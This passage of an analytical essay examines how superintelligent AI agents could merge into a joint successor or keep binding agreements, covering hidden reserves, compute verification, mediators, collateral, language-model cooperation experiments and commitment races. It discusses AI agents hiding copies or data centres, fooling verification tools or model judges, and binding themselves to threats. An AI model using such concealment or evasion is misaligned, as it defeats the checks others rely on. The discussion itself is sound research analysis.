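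In each of the two games, a pair of expected payoffs can occur in equilibrium if and only if some joint plan yields those payoffs and each player gets at least its security level.

1. No equilibrium of either game gives a player less than its security level. In the program game, the player could switch to a program that ignores its input and uses the player's safest strategy. In the merge game, it could submit a plan that the other player will not match, with the safest strategy as its fallback.
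2. Now take a joint plan that gives both players at least their security levels. In the merge game, both submit this plan, and each chooses the fallback that hurts the other most. If A changes its plan, the plans no longer match and B's fallback holds A to its security level, so A doesn't gain. The same is true of B.
3. In the program game, matching programs enforce the plan, as in Tennenholtz's proof. To make a joint random draw, each player also attaches a number to its program. For the throne, each attaches 0 or 1 at random. If the total is even, A takes the throne, and if it is odd, B does. As long as A picks at random, both results are equally likely whatever B picks, so B can't gain by choosing its number cleverly. Larger ranges of numbers give other probabilities.

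This allows more payoffs than Tennenholtz's theorem, which covers only those that players can produce by randomising independently. But in the third step the players must choose their numbers without seeing each other's, because, as Dai noticed, whoever chose second could otherwise decide the result. To ensure this, each player can first publish a hash of its number, padded with random characters so that nobody can guess it, and then both can reveal their numbers. A player that refuses to reveal its number is treated as having submitted a different program.

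Dai added that a transfer stage would not change what the players can achieve in the merge game, because they can program the successor to use their fallbacks if either of them withholds anything in the transfer.

The proof assumes that the successor will do what the plan says and that a failed merger leaves both players where they started. In practice, a party that revealed its weak points during the negotiations might no longer be able to guarantee itself as much as before. Code-reading and merging also require different evidence. Code-reading requires B to know, throughout the agreement, what code A is running. A merger requires certainty about only one machine, the successor, on one occasion, but it also requires proof that A has kept nothing back.

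### Hidden reserves and copies

B could transfer everything that A knows about but keep a secret data centre. It could also hide a copy of itself on a small machine and wait, or build a second successor that serves only its own values. The safeguard does not prevent any of this, because the successor sees a transfer from B and concludes that B has complied.

How much harm a reserve could do depends on how much B stands to lose. Suppose the joint plan gives B 0.4 of everything, and B's hidden reserve could overthrow the successor with probability *q*. If the attack succeeded, B would get everything, worth 1. If it failed, the successor would stop serving B's values, and B would get 0. B therefore attacks only if *q* is greater than 0.4, so a tiny reserve is not worth using against a successor that controls nearly all the world's resources. If the plan gave B only 0.1, a reserve with an 11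 percent chance of success would be enough, so very unequal mergers are less secure. These thresholds apply only if the successor can tell who attacked it and its program allows it to cut B's share.

Participants in *How could AIs see each other's source code?* disagreed about this danger. One thought the original agents would not have to shut down, because a successor that can cooperate with both of them would outcompete them. Another replied that an agent might do better to strike decisively while the cooperators were busy putting their resources to use. In the terms used above, they disagreed about the size of *q*, which depends on how much a surprise attack can achieve against a much larger opponent.

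A participant in the same discussion proposed a way to detect hidden computation. If B knows that A has 100 units of computing power and that A's agreed program needs 10, B can set A puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check and that take up the other 90. A then has no capacity left for anything secret. The participant admitted that B must already know how much computing power A has. If A secretly has 150 units, it can solve all the puzzles and still have 50 to spare. A could also find a faster way to solve them. An honest agent, meanwhile, would be nearly defenceless while it worked on the puzzles.

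### Compromised tools

Watching the construction is useful only if the agents can trust their tools. A compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip, could add instructions that appear nowhere in the source code both agents approved. A doctored chip or camera could do similar damage. To guard against this, each agent can bring its own tools. If each writes a compiler to the same exact specification and the compiled programs differ by even one instruction, they know something is wrong. The check fails if one agent has corrupted both compilers in the same way.

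*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a way for governments or companies that distrust each other to check computing in existing data centres. Devices would tap the network cables of a monitored facility and record what its machines do. The facility would keep the records and give the inspector only signed hashes of them. The inspector could later challenge any record, and several trusted computers of different designs would repeat the computation to see whether the results match, without confidential data leaving the building. The working paper says the design still needs theoretical criticism before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory.

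The agents could build a successor in a facility of this kind, but a commenter under *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out that such monitoring covers only hardware its owner has enrolled. The commenter also argues that the monitoring would slow permitted and forbidden work alike, which would give everyone a reason to move serious work to other machines. For superintelligent agents, the tools would have to withstand an opponent that may know their weaknesses better than their makers do.

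### Assets that are hard to hand over

Agents can't transfer an indivisible asset, such as command of a weapons system, in instalments. Another example, which a commenter raised with Dai, is a privilege or obligation that involves someone outside the merger. If an ally has promised to defend A, A can't transfer that promise to the successor without the ally's consent. The agents would have to consult such outsiders during the design stage, which adds parties to the negotiation.

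Dai's 2008 post has the agents transfer all their information along with their physical assets, but whoever gives information away still has it. B can give the successor the password to a missile base and still remember it. The successor therefore has to change every password and lock as soon as it takes over, and it can change only the ones it knows about. It has no similar remedy for secret knowledge of how to build a new weapon. B keeps that knowledge unless it and all its copies actually shut down, so the final shutdown matters more for information than for factories.

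### Parties that are light-years apart

Two agents ten light-years apart can't both watch one building site directly. If they build the successor near A, B has to rely on a delegate whose reports take ten years to arrive. B's resources stay where they are, so the successor also needs a copy of itself there to manage them. A participant in the discussion about source code asked what would stop the two copies from diverging. The question is serious because neither copy can get a reply from the other in less than twenty years.

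Dai regarded such problems as details of implementation. If AIs preferred to merge into a machine spread over several places, he expected them to work out how its parts would recognise each other and reach common decisions. This seems reasonable for data centres on one planet, but over ten light-years the safeguard becomes slow. If both agents transfer control on an agreed day, the copy near A learns of B's transfer ten years later and has to act for A alone until then. In that time either agent could grow much stronger than the other, and the copies would have to honour terms based on a balance of power that no longer existed.

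### A party that could win outright

A party that is certain to win a war has little reason to merge. In Fearon's model, if A is sure of victory but would lose 0.05 by fighting, B can get at most 0.05. If A would lose nothing by fighting, B would get nothing. A participant in a later discussion applied the same logic to an AI that only wants paperclips, arguing that you should switch it off if you would lose nothing by doing so. But if a war would destroy a quantity X of resources, you do better to merge with it and spend X/2 on paperclips.

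The balance of power can also change while the successor is under construction. Suppose A and B agree on shares of 0.6 and 0.4 when A would win a war with probability 0.6. If A's chance rises to 0.8 before the transfer and A would lose 0.05 by fighting, A expects 0.75 from attacking, more than its share of 0.6, so it abandons the project. A party that expects to grow stronger therefore has a motive to prolong the talks. The agents could build quickly or agree on shares that change with each side's strength. Secure joint construction can't enforce anything until both sides have transferred their resources, so the parties need some other reason to keep the peace until then.

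One answer in *How could AIs see each other's source code?* describes two governments that distrust each other exchanging hostages in a neutral country. Each brings guns and some extra hostages, and threatens to shoot the extra hostages if the exchange goes badly. Two agents could protect the site where they build their joint successor in a similar way, provided each could seriously hurt the other. Such a threat would not deter a party that could win outright.

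### When only two blocs remain

Some minds may be unable to merge into a new machine. Dai thought they could do just as well by rewriting their own goals to match, provided a trusted third party verified the changes and enforced the agreement. As more minds joined, they would form ever larger blocs with common goals.

While there are at least three blocs, one of them can act as the third party when two others combine, although it won't be neutral. Suppose A, B and C each control a third of the world's resources, and C has to certify that A and B have both rewritten their goals. If the deal succeeds, C will face a single rival with twice its resources. C could refuse, or take a bribe from B to certify a change that B never made. When only two blocs are left, no outsider can certify the deal, and Dai concluded that the process might stop there, short of a singleton.

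Secure joint construction avoids this problem for agents willing to let a successor replace them, because each agent checks the new machine for itself. Two blocs that can't or won't do this could still use the technique to build the missing third party. A machine that only inspects other minds might be much simpler than a superintelligence, so both blocs could check every part of it. But it would have to inspect the minds of two existing superintelligent blocs, which is the task that joint construction was meant to avoid. If it also had to force a cheating bloc to comply, it would need to be stronger than either bloc, which would make it a guardian.

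## Binding agreements between agents that stay separate

Agents that can't merge, or prefer not to, can still make binding agreements. Each keeps its own resources and values and remains able to cheat, so the agreement has to be one that neither gains by breaking.

A *self-enforcing commitment* is one that each party does best to keep, given what the others will do. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) describes how two parties can sustain one without a court. They judge for themselves whether a breach has occurred, and the injured party can respond only by ending the agreement. Each party therefore weighs the gain from a breach against the future benefits it would lose once the other found out.

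A promise alone does not change the payoffs. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection is self-enforcing, so an agreement can be self-enforcing and still leave both agents worse off than if they had both cooperated.

Designers could also build an agent that keeps its word even when breaking it would benefit the agent. Such a commitment would hold even if the payoffs changed enough to make cheating worthwhile, which would end a self-enforcing agreement. But the other side needs proof that the built-in commitment exists. Programs that read each other's code combine self-enforcement with built-in commitment, because each agent has an interest in submitting its program, which then runs as written. Agents that can bind themselves this way can also commit to carrying out threats.

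### Repetition

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating throughout is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ), where δ is the weight on the next round. A betrayal earns 3 once, so the threat to defect forever afterwards sustains cooperation when

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3.

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting, and the denominator is the difference between the payoffs from betraying a cooperator and from mutual defection. The weight must also include the chance of another round. An agent that values the next round at 0.9 of this one, but sees only a 30 percent chance of reaching it, has a weight of 0.27 and defects.

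This assumes that the other side notices a defection at once. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, adds a delay before it can detect a breach and respond. If a cheat can collect a payoff of 3 per round for *n* rounds before the other side reacts, cooperation requires δ<sup>*n*</sup> ≥ 1/3. The minimum δ rises from 0.33 with a delay of one round to 0.80 with five and 0.90 with ten. Agents that can hide a breach for a long time must therefore be very patient to cooperate, and better monitoring can make up for impatience.

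Fearon also finds that lopsided deals are harder to enforce between equally powerful parties, because the side with the worse terms has less to lose. If an agreement gave B only 1 per round and B could still get 3 by defecting, B would need a weight of at least 2/3 to keep the agreement.

Permanent retaliation is a poor response to mistakes. If there is a 1 percent chance in each round that one side wrongly believes the other has cheated, cooperation ends for good after 100 rounds on average. The agents could instead defect for one round and then resume cooperating. A cheat then gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so this deters cheating when δ is at least 1/2. The agents have to be more patient than under permanent retaliation, but an error interrupts cooperation for only one round.

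Repetition fails if one strike can end the game. Suppose that when A defects against a cooperating B, it destroys B with probability *q* and then collects both sides' benefits, worth 4 per round. If B survives, both get 0 from then on. Cooperation now requires

δ(3 − 4*q*) ≥ 1.

With no chance of destroying B, the minimum weight is still 1/3. At *q* = 0.25 it is 1/2, and above *q* = 0.5 no weight below 1 is enough. Beyond that point, a more patient agent gains more by attacking, because it cares more about the long period in which it would own everything. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) make a similar argument about war in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*. If doing better than an opponent now also means doing better in the future, the rewards of fighting compound, and war can be rational even when both sides know all the facts.

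### Collateral

Agents that can't rely on future rounds could each deposit something valuable that they lose if they defect. Defecting gains an agent 1 whatever the other agent does, so a deposit worth more than 1 to its owner makes cooperation the better choice. With a deposit of 1.5, an agent that betrays a cooperator ends up with 1.5 instead of the 2 it would have got by cooperating.

Collateral works like a guardian's fine paid in advance. The holder does not have to pursue a cheater, because it can keep the deposit. But it still has to determine who cheated, and as with a fine, the more often it errs, the larger the deposit has to be.

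The parties also have to decide what happens to a forfeited deposit. If the holder keeps it, the holder profits from convicting the innocent. If it goes to the injured party, each side has a reason to make false accusations. Destroying it removes both temptations, but the holder could still take a bribe or steal all the deposits.

The size of the deposit is a greater difficulty for superintelligent agents. If A could take all of B's resources in a surprise attack that was sure to succeed, A would have to deposit something worth more to it than those resources. Two agents of equal size would have to deposit nearly everything they had, and whoever held the deposits would be more powerful than either of them.

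They could exchange hostages instead of using a holder. A might place an irreplaceable archive in B's territory, where B could destroy it but would gain nothing by keeping it. But B could threaten to destroy it to extract better terms, and A might recover it in the same attack that broke the agreement. They could also use a program that runs on many computers and that no single party controls. It could hold money that exists only as entries in its own records, but someone would have to tell it whether an army had crossed a border.

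*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a close relative of collateral, a contract that makes players pay one another depending on what they do. Suppose A and B sign a contract under which a defector pays the other 1.5. Each then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, because their payments to each other cancel out.

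Tewolde and colleagues note that, as Jackson and Wilkie showed in 2005, payments each player commits to separately do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For payments to work, both players have to accept the contract before it takes effect. Tewolde and colleagues also point out that players often can't transfer utility, since an object may be worth much less to the person who receives it than to the person who gives it up. Groups with very different values would often have this problem. The contract also needs some way to make a defector pay.

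### Exchange in small slices

Separate agents can also trade in instalments, as suggested for the transfer to a joint successor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, each agent can give a gift that lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. If both give, each gains 2. Suppose they divide each gift into 100 slices, exchange one slice at a time, and stop as soon as either withholds one. Giving a slice lowers the giver's payoff by 0.01, which is the most a betrayed agent can lose. An agent that withholds a slice early on saves 0.01 but forfeits a gain of 0.02 on every later slice.

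The difficulty is that nothing follows the last slice, so each agent saves 0.01 by withholding it. Since both can foresee this, they have nothing to lose by withholding slice 99 either. The same reasoning applies to slice 98 and so on back to the first, so two perfectly rational agents would never begin. Cooperation unravels in the same way in a repeated game with a known final round.

One way to address the last-period problem is to keep the agents from knowing which step is last. Tewolde and colleagues consider this uncertainty crucial for rational cooperation in repeated games, and their experiments continue or end at random after each round. Fearon gives the problem little weight because it disappears under small changes to the model, such as assuming that the players do not all know the final date. That assumption is reasonable for governments, but agents that can inspect each other's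 plans and stocks might know exactly when an exchange will end.

The agents could also give half of what remains at every step, so that no step is the last. An agent that withholds its share at any step keeps what it would have given up, but loses future gains worth up to twice as much. Cooperation holds if each agent gives gains at the next step at least 2/3 the weight of gains now. This works for money or energy, but not for warheads, because the last one can't usefully be halved.

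A small deposit solves the problem more directly. If the first agent to withhold a slice loses a deposit worth slightly more than 0.01, neither agent gains by withholding one, even at the end. Slicing therefore reduces the necessary collateral to about a hundredth of what a single exchange would require, which may be little enough for the agents to trust a holder with it. The prospect of later trade would also deter withholding if it were worth more than the last slice.

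This assumes that every slice is about equally important, which may not be true of weapons. If handing over the fifty-first of 100 slices lets the other side seize the remaining 49, handing it over puts everything at risk. Two agents can keep their relative strength constant by disarming at the same rate, but disarming makes hidden weapons more valuable. Five secret missiles that matter little when each side openly has 100 may be decisive when neither openly has any.

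### Mediators that act only for those who sign up

A *mediator*, as Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz use the word, is a third party that acts for any player who asks it to. It announces in advance what it will do for each possible set of players who ask, but it can neither force players to join nor control those who stay out.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both sign up, and defects on behalf of an agent that signs up alone. The table gives A's payoff first.

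| | B cooperates alone | B defects alone | B signs up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates alone | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |
| A defects alone | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A signs up | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B signs up, A gets 2 by signing up, 0 by staying out and defecting, and −1 by staying out and cooperating. If B stays out, A gets the same by signing up as by defecting. A therefore never loses by signing up instead of defecting, and the same is true of B. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because neither agent gains by being the only one to sign up. The rule has the same effect as CliqueBot, except that the agents have to trust one mediator instead of reading each other's programs.

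According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that every symmetric game, where all players are in the same position, has a mediator that achieves the highest total payoff and that everyone can rationally join. They were mainly interested in agreements that hold even if several players leave together, which matters when some agents might ally against the rest.

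Ivanov and colleagues trained mediators by trial and error alongside the agents they served. If a mediator simply maximised its members' total payoff, agents could refuse to join, either because their interests differed from the mediator's or because they wanted to exploit those who had joined. The researchers had to add constraints that made joining worthwhile for each agent.

They also varied the *commitment window*, the number of steps for which an agent hands control to the mediator. With a window of one step, an agent can leave at any time. A longer window gives the mediator more power, because agents can't leave as soon as betrayal becomes profitable. If agents permanently handed over control of all their resources, the mediator would be much like a joint successor.

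A mediator is still a third party, even though it punishes only by acting for its members. In the model, an agent that signs up can no longer act for itself. If the agents have armies, the mediator must therefore control the armies of everyone who signs, at least until the window closes, and it could betray its members during that time. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, a 2021 paper, also lets the mediator respond to the actions of players who stay out, so it would have to observe them too. The rule in the table is short enough for anyone to check, but it is hard to make sure that the machine follows this rule and nothing else.

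### Language models and sealed hardware

Tewolde and colleagues tested how well language models use some of these devices. Six models, counting one run both with and without reasoning, played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. The models themselves proposed and voted on the rules for mediators and contracts. In the reputation games, players changed partners every round and saw each new partner's record, which in one version also covered that partner's past partners.

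In the table, 0 is the result of universal defection and 100 is the result of universal cooperation. The last column shows the researchers' calculation of how a population would change if the more successful models became more common.

| Device | Average over all pairings and groups | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition with the same partners | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32 | not calculated |
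| Reputation, longer chain of records | 23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Payment contract | 80 | 100 |

In theory, repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller form of reputation can all support full cooperation, so the differences between them come from how the models played. Contracts and mediators worked best partly because one well-designed proposal was often enough for everyone. The weakest models, such as GPT-4o, often failed to use a good mediator when one was available. All six models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models may do better.

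These results provide little evidence about enforcement, because the experiment's software made every payment and carried out every mediator's rule exactly. No model could withhold a payment it had promised or take back control from a mediator. The models could often recognise and accept a good agreement when the software guaranteed that it would hold.

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose using a language model as the third party. Parties who distrust each other would agree on a model, a question, and limits on the model's inputs and outputs. Two millionaires could learn which of them is richer by giving their figures to a model that can answer only "first" or "second". Superintelligent agents could use the same method for questions that are hard to write as a formula, such as whether A's confidential factory records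 are consistent with a treaty.

The model must keep no memory of what it reads, and information may leave only through the agreed channels. The model must also be competent and trustworthy. Shumailov and colleagues say that present technology only partly meets these conditions, and that the guarantees would be weaker than those of cryptography. They concede that their scheme replaces one trusted third party with another, but argue that the parties would be relying on the model's design and the restrictions around it rather than on someone's honesty.

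*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a prototype that runs a language model inside sealed hardware, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to read. The hardware produces signed evidence of what it ran. The model was trained to resist requests for confidential passages, and a monitor rewrites any answer that would reveal them. These changes lowered the model's performance on other tasks by less than 6 percentage points. Fully cryptographic alternatives can take hundreds of seconds to produce each word or part of a word.

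This is progress towards a private adviser or judge, but Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer. They also set aside *side-channel attacks*, which extract secrets from clues such as a chip's timing or power use. A superintelligent agent would try such attacks. They tested the model on questions about private documents, lists and databases, but never had it settle a dispute between parties with a great deal to gain from misleading it.

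Shumailov and colleagues explain that the parties can fully check a model in sealed hardware only if its weights are public. But public weights also let each party search in private for inputs that make the model give the wrong answer. If A found a way of writing its records that made any breach look innocent, B could not rely on the model's verdicts, even after verifying the model. The agents could require several different models to agree, though a powerful enough agent might learn to fool them all.

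A sealed model also cannot enforce its own rulings. After a ruling that A has broken the treaty, B can stop cooperating, or whoever holds A's deposit can keep the deposit. If the parties gave the model control of their weapons so that it could enforce its rulings itself, they would have to trust it as much as they would a guardian.

### Separate agents or a full merger

Separate agents can correct mistakes that a joint successor may make permanent. If B discovers that its negotiators misjudged what B's group wanted, B can ask for new terms or let the agreement lapse. Once B has given everything to a successor and shut down, nobody is left to object. But if they stay separate, A and B have to keep watching each other, and the agreement has to remain worthwhile for both as circumstances change.

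In an example with invented numbers, two agents' resources yield 1 unit per period, and both agents value each period at 0.9 of the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10. Monitoring their agreement uses 0.02 per period, or 0.2 over the whole stream, while building a merged successor uses 0.05 once. Merging therefore saves 0.15, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a fatal and irreparable flaw in the successor is below about 1.5 percent. If the separate agents also face a 0.2 percent risk in each period that their agreement collapses and ruins them both, that limit rises to about 3.2 percent.

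The calculation understates the case for a merger because it leaves out the gains from pursuing worldwide aims together and treats every flaw as fatal. Still, it suggests that even small doubts about the successor could outweigh the burden of monitoring, unless agreements between separate agents are quite likely to fail.

The agents could also take an intermediate approach, giving a mediator control of a few resources for a short commitment period, then extending both the period and the range of resources if the mediator performed well. They could still withdraw as long as each kept enough resources to defend itself.

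## Dividing the gains, and the use of threats

Two agents that can enforce any agreement still have to choose one. If A holds out for 0.65 of a disputed resource and B for 0.45, they may go to war even though both would have honored either division.

When Dai proposed secure joint construction, a participant in the discussion objected that it did nothing to make bargaining easier. Dai agreed and said he was "trying to eliminate courts, not bargaining". He added that eliminating both would be better but might be too ambitious. When someone asked how agreements could exist without a solution to bargaining, he answered that he was treating bargaining as a separate problem and assuming that AIs had some way to solve it.

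### Which obstacle is larger

In a later discussion, a commenter named bargaining as a big obstacle, citing war and a married couple arguing over the dishes. Dai argued that enforcement is usually the greater obstacle among people, and pointed to two cases where better bargaining would not help. Large companies suffer from shirking and infighting, and universities can enforce a rule that rewards papers but not one that rewards work on the most important problems.

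Another contributor to these discussions thought instead that AIs would find enforcement easy once they had solved bargaining. He considered bargaining itself hard, and thought the hardest part was telling it apart from extortion.

The two views are compatible. Dai's examples involve people who cannot verify each other's intentions. If AIs can verify each other's intentions, more of the remaining difficulty is in bargaining.

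### Rules for choosing a deal

Dai suggested that AIs with access to their own utility functions could use formal bargaining solutions. These are rules that select one outcome from all those the parties could agree on. They start from the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if there is no agreement. John Nash proposed the best-known rule in 1950. With *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> as the disagreement payoffs, the *Nash bargaining solution* is the outcome that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains,

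(U<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub>)(U<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>),

among outcomes that leave neither party below its disagreement payoff. Rescaling one party's utilities multiplies every product by the same number, so this rule avoids the problem of scale that affects weights in a merged utility function.

Suppose A and B are dividing one unit, each party's utility is its share, and war would leave A with 0.5 and B with 0.3. If A gets *x*, the product of their gains over war is (*x* − 0.5)(0.7 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 0.6, leaving B with 0.4. Each gets its war payoff plus half of the 0.2 that war would destroy.

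Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. In this example each could gain at most 0.2, so the result is again 0.6 and 0.4.

The two rules can give different divisions when one party's utility is curved. Suppose war would leave both with nothing, A's utility is its share of the resource, and B's is the square root of its share. Nash's rule gives A about 0.67 of the resource and B 0.33. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives A 0.62 and B 0.38, because each party then gets 62 percent of its maximum utility. A will prefer the first rule and B the second, so even agents that can calculate both results still have to bargain over which rule to use.

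### How threats improve the terms

Both rules depend on what would happen without an agreement, so an agent can get a larger share by changing that. In the example with linear utilities, suppose A can bind itself to fight a more destructive war, which would leave A with 0.4 and B with 0. The product becomes (*x* − 0.4)(1 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 0.7. A now gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3. In general, A's share is

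(1 + *d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>)/2,

so a threat pays whenever carrying it out would hurt B more than A.

If A couldn't commit itself, B could ignore this threat, because once talks had failed, A would choose the ordinary war, worth 0.5 to it, over the destructive one, worth 0.4. But A could submit a program that is certain to fight the destructive war, and B could read that program. The ability to commit therefore makes threats useful, and transparency makes them believable, as it does promises.

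B can also make threats. In the table, each agent commits in advance to one kind of war. The numbers for B's threat are invented, and each cell gives A's payoff first.

| | B threatens ordinary war | B threatens destructive war |
|---|---|---|
| A threatens ordinary war | War: 0.5, 0.3. Deal: 0.6, 0.4 | War: 0.1, 0.2. Deal: 0.45, 0.55 |
| A threatens destructive war | War: 0.4, 0. Deal: 0.7, 0.3 | War: 0, 0. Deal: 0.5, 0.5 |

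Each agent gets a better deal by threatening the destructive war, whatever the other does, so both threaten it and divide the resource equally. Nothing is lost if the talks always succeed, but if they fail, the war destroys the whole resource instead of a fifth of it. If talks fail one time in ten, the expected loss rises from 2% of the resource to 10%.

The agents might try to rule out threats by ignoring any action that one side would choose only to influence the other. A would fight the ordinary war anyway if the talks failed, but would choose the destructive one only to frighten B. This is a reasonable test, but A could get around it by rebuilding itself to prefer destructive wars, or by keeping only weapons that cause enormous damage. B would then have to work out what A would have been like with nobody to threaten.

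### Commitment races

An agent can also bind itself to a demand. If B learns that A can't accept less than 0.65, B's best response is to take the remaining 0.35, which is still better than war. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents that care only about the consequences of their actions will therefore hurry to commit before others do. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might back down, and they back down themselves when they believe a threat. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to throw away the steering wheel wins.

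Suppose A can commit to demanding 0.65 and B to demanding 0.45, and each must decide whether to commit without knowing the other's decision. If neither commits, they agree on Nash's division. If both commit, their demands are incompatible and they fight the ordinary war.

| | B waits | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| A commits | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.5, 0.3 |

An agent that commits gains 0.05 if the other waits and loses 0.05 if the other also commits, so each does best to commit if it thinks the other is less than 50 percent likely to. In the equilibrium where neither has an advantage, each commits half the time and they fight a quarter of the time. On average A gets 0.575 and B 0.375, which is worse for both than if neither had been able to commit.

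Greedier demands make war more likely. If each agent demands a fraction *s* of the 0.2 that peace saves, and *s* is above one half, each commits with probability 2*s* − 1 in this equilibrium. The demands above correspond to *s* = 0.75. At *s* = 0.9, each commits 80 percent of the time, so they fight 64 percent of the time. An agent that waits gets so little from a greedy opponent that it has hardly anything to lose by committing too.

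Kokotajlo notes that who commits first depends on what each agent knows about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not on clock time. If A predicts B's demand by reading B's program, A is like a driver in a game of chicken who sees the other driver throw out the steering wheel. A might do better to commit before reading anything, which would defeat much of the purpose of transparency.

Superintelligent agents would presumably see the danger, but Kokotajlo replies that they face pressure to commit before they have finished thinking, so they may bind themselves while they are less wise than they will become. He imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One considers any demand above the Nash solution to be bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into all-out war. With the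 curved utility function above, A would insist on 0.67 of the resource and B on 0.38. These demands add up to 1.05, so they would fight over a twentieth of the resource.

Devastating threats are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo points out that an AI could bind itself by changing its code, could prove that it had done so, and might be harder to retaliate against than a person. He was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, though in a note added in 2020 he called the subject one of the most important to think about.

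### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

One reply is to make greedy demands unprofitable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described a version of this in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Suppose you and another agent play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and would get 12 each if you both always cooperated or 8 each if you both always defected. You consider 12 each fair, but the other agent honestly believes that 11 for you and 13 for itself is fair. Accepting its terms gives others a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness, while refusing every compromise leaves you both with 8.

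Yudkowsky's solution is to accept a deal worth 10 to you and 11 to the other agent. The other agent gets less than the 12 you think it deserves, so it hasn't profited from its view of fairness, and you both get more than 8. You would also accept deals that are more unfair to you, provided the other agent gets less as the unfairness increases. The later post *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes this approach by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited.

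In a related version, B decides at random whether to accept an unfair offer. Suppose B considers 0.4 its fair share, but A demands 0.65 and offers B only 0.35. If B accepts with probability *r* and otherwise fights, A expects 0.65*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*), which is less than the 0.6 A would get from a fair offer when *r* is below two thirds. B therefore accepts slightly less than two thirds of the time, so A does best by making the fair offer. B must refuse greedier demands more often. If A demands 0.68, B can accept only about 55 percent of the time.

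This works well for honest disagreements. In the dispute over whether to use Nash's rule or Kalai and Smorodinsky's, B would have to refuse A's demand only about 7 percent of the time to make the demand unprofitable. The resulting small chance of war is far better than the certain war in Kokotajlo's example.

It also works against threats, provided B keeps judging fairness by the ordinary war. If A threatens the war that leaves it with 0.4 and B with nothing, then demands 0.7, B can again remove A's gain by accepting slightly less than two thirds of the time. But B now loses more by resisting, since it expects about 0.2 instead of the 0.3 it would get by giving in.

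The policy deters only agents that learn of it before they commit. If A has already bound itself to demand 0.65 because it expected B to give in, B's refusals cannot change A's demand, and they fight roughly a third of the time. B could make an exception for agents that committed without knowing the policy, but then A would have a reason to avoid learning about it. Yudkowsky also assumes that each agent already has a fair outcome in mind, and his method does not determine what that outcome should be.

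A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed a less wasteful compromise, in which each agent receives what the other thinks it deserves. In the four-round example, you would get 11 and the other agent 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But each agent sets the other's payoff without affecting its own, so it could lower its estimate of what the other deserves as a punishment, or threaten to do so, which brings back the problem the method was supposed to solve.

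### Commitments with conditions

If unconditional demands cause collisions, agents could write exceptions into them. A might commit to demanding 0.65 unless B has already made an incompatible demand. But B then knows A will back down, so B makes the incompatible demand.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how this leads to failure even when programs can read each other. Two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these payoffs, and the third is worth 1 to both. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both principals get 0. A principal could submit a flexible program, which chooses that principal's favourite slot but accepts the other principal's favourite if the other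 program always chooses it. Each principal may expect the other to submit this flexible program, and therefore submit one that always chooses their own favourite slot, in which case both get 0.

Another proposal is a compulsory waiting period before any commitment becomes binding. When it ends, each party confirms or withdraws its commitment, and may let its choice depend on what the others have decided. A and B would have time to notice that their demands conflict, but they could then start a new race to confirm first.

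### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach lets agents keep their incompatible demands but reduces the resulting damage. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with, and sometimes makes one better off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer gave the first formal account in 2022. In their model, the parties bargain through delegates and can change the delegates' goals.

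If the delegates would normally threaten each other with a real war, their principals could tell them to treat a harmless substitute as if it were just as bad. Delegates who play games with the same structure in the same way will then make the same demands and reach agreement just as often as before, but a failure will do less harm. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume this consistency, and that delegates avoid plainly inferior options, but they do not need to know how likely the delegates are to fail.

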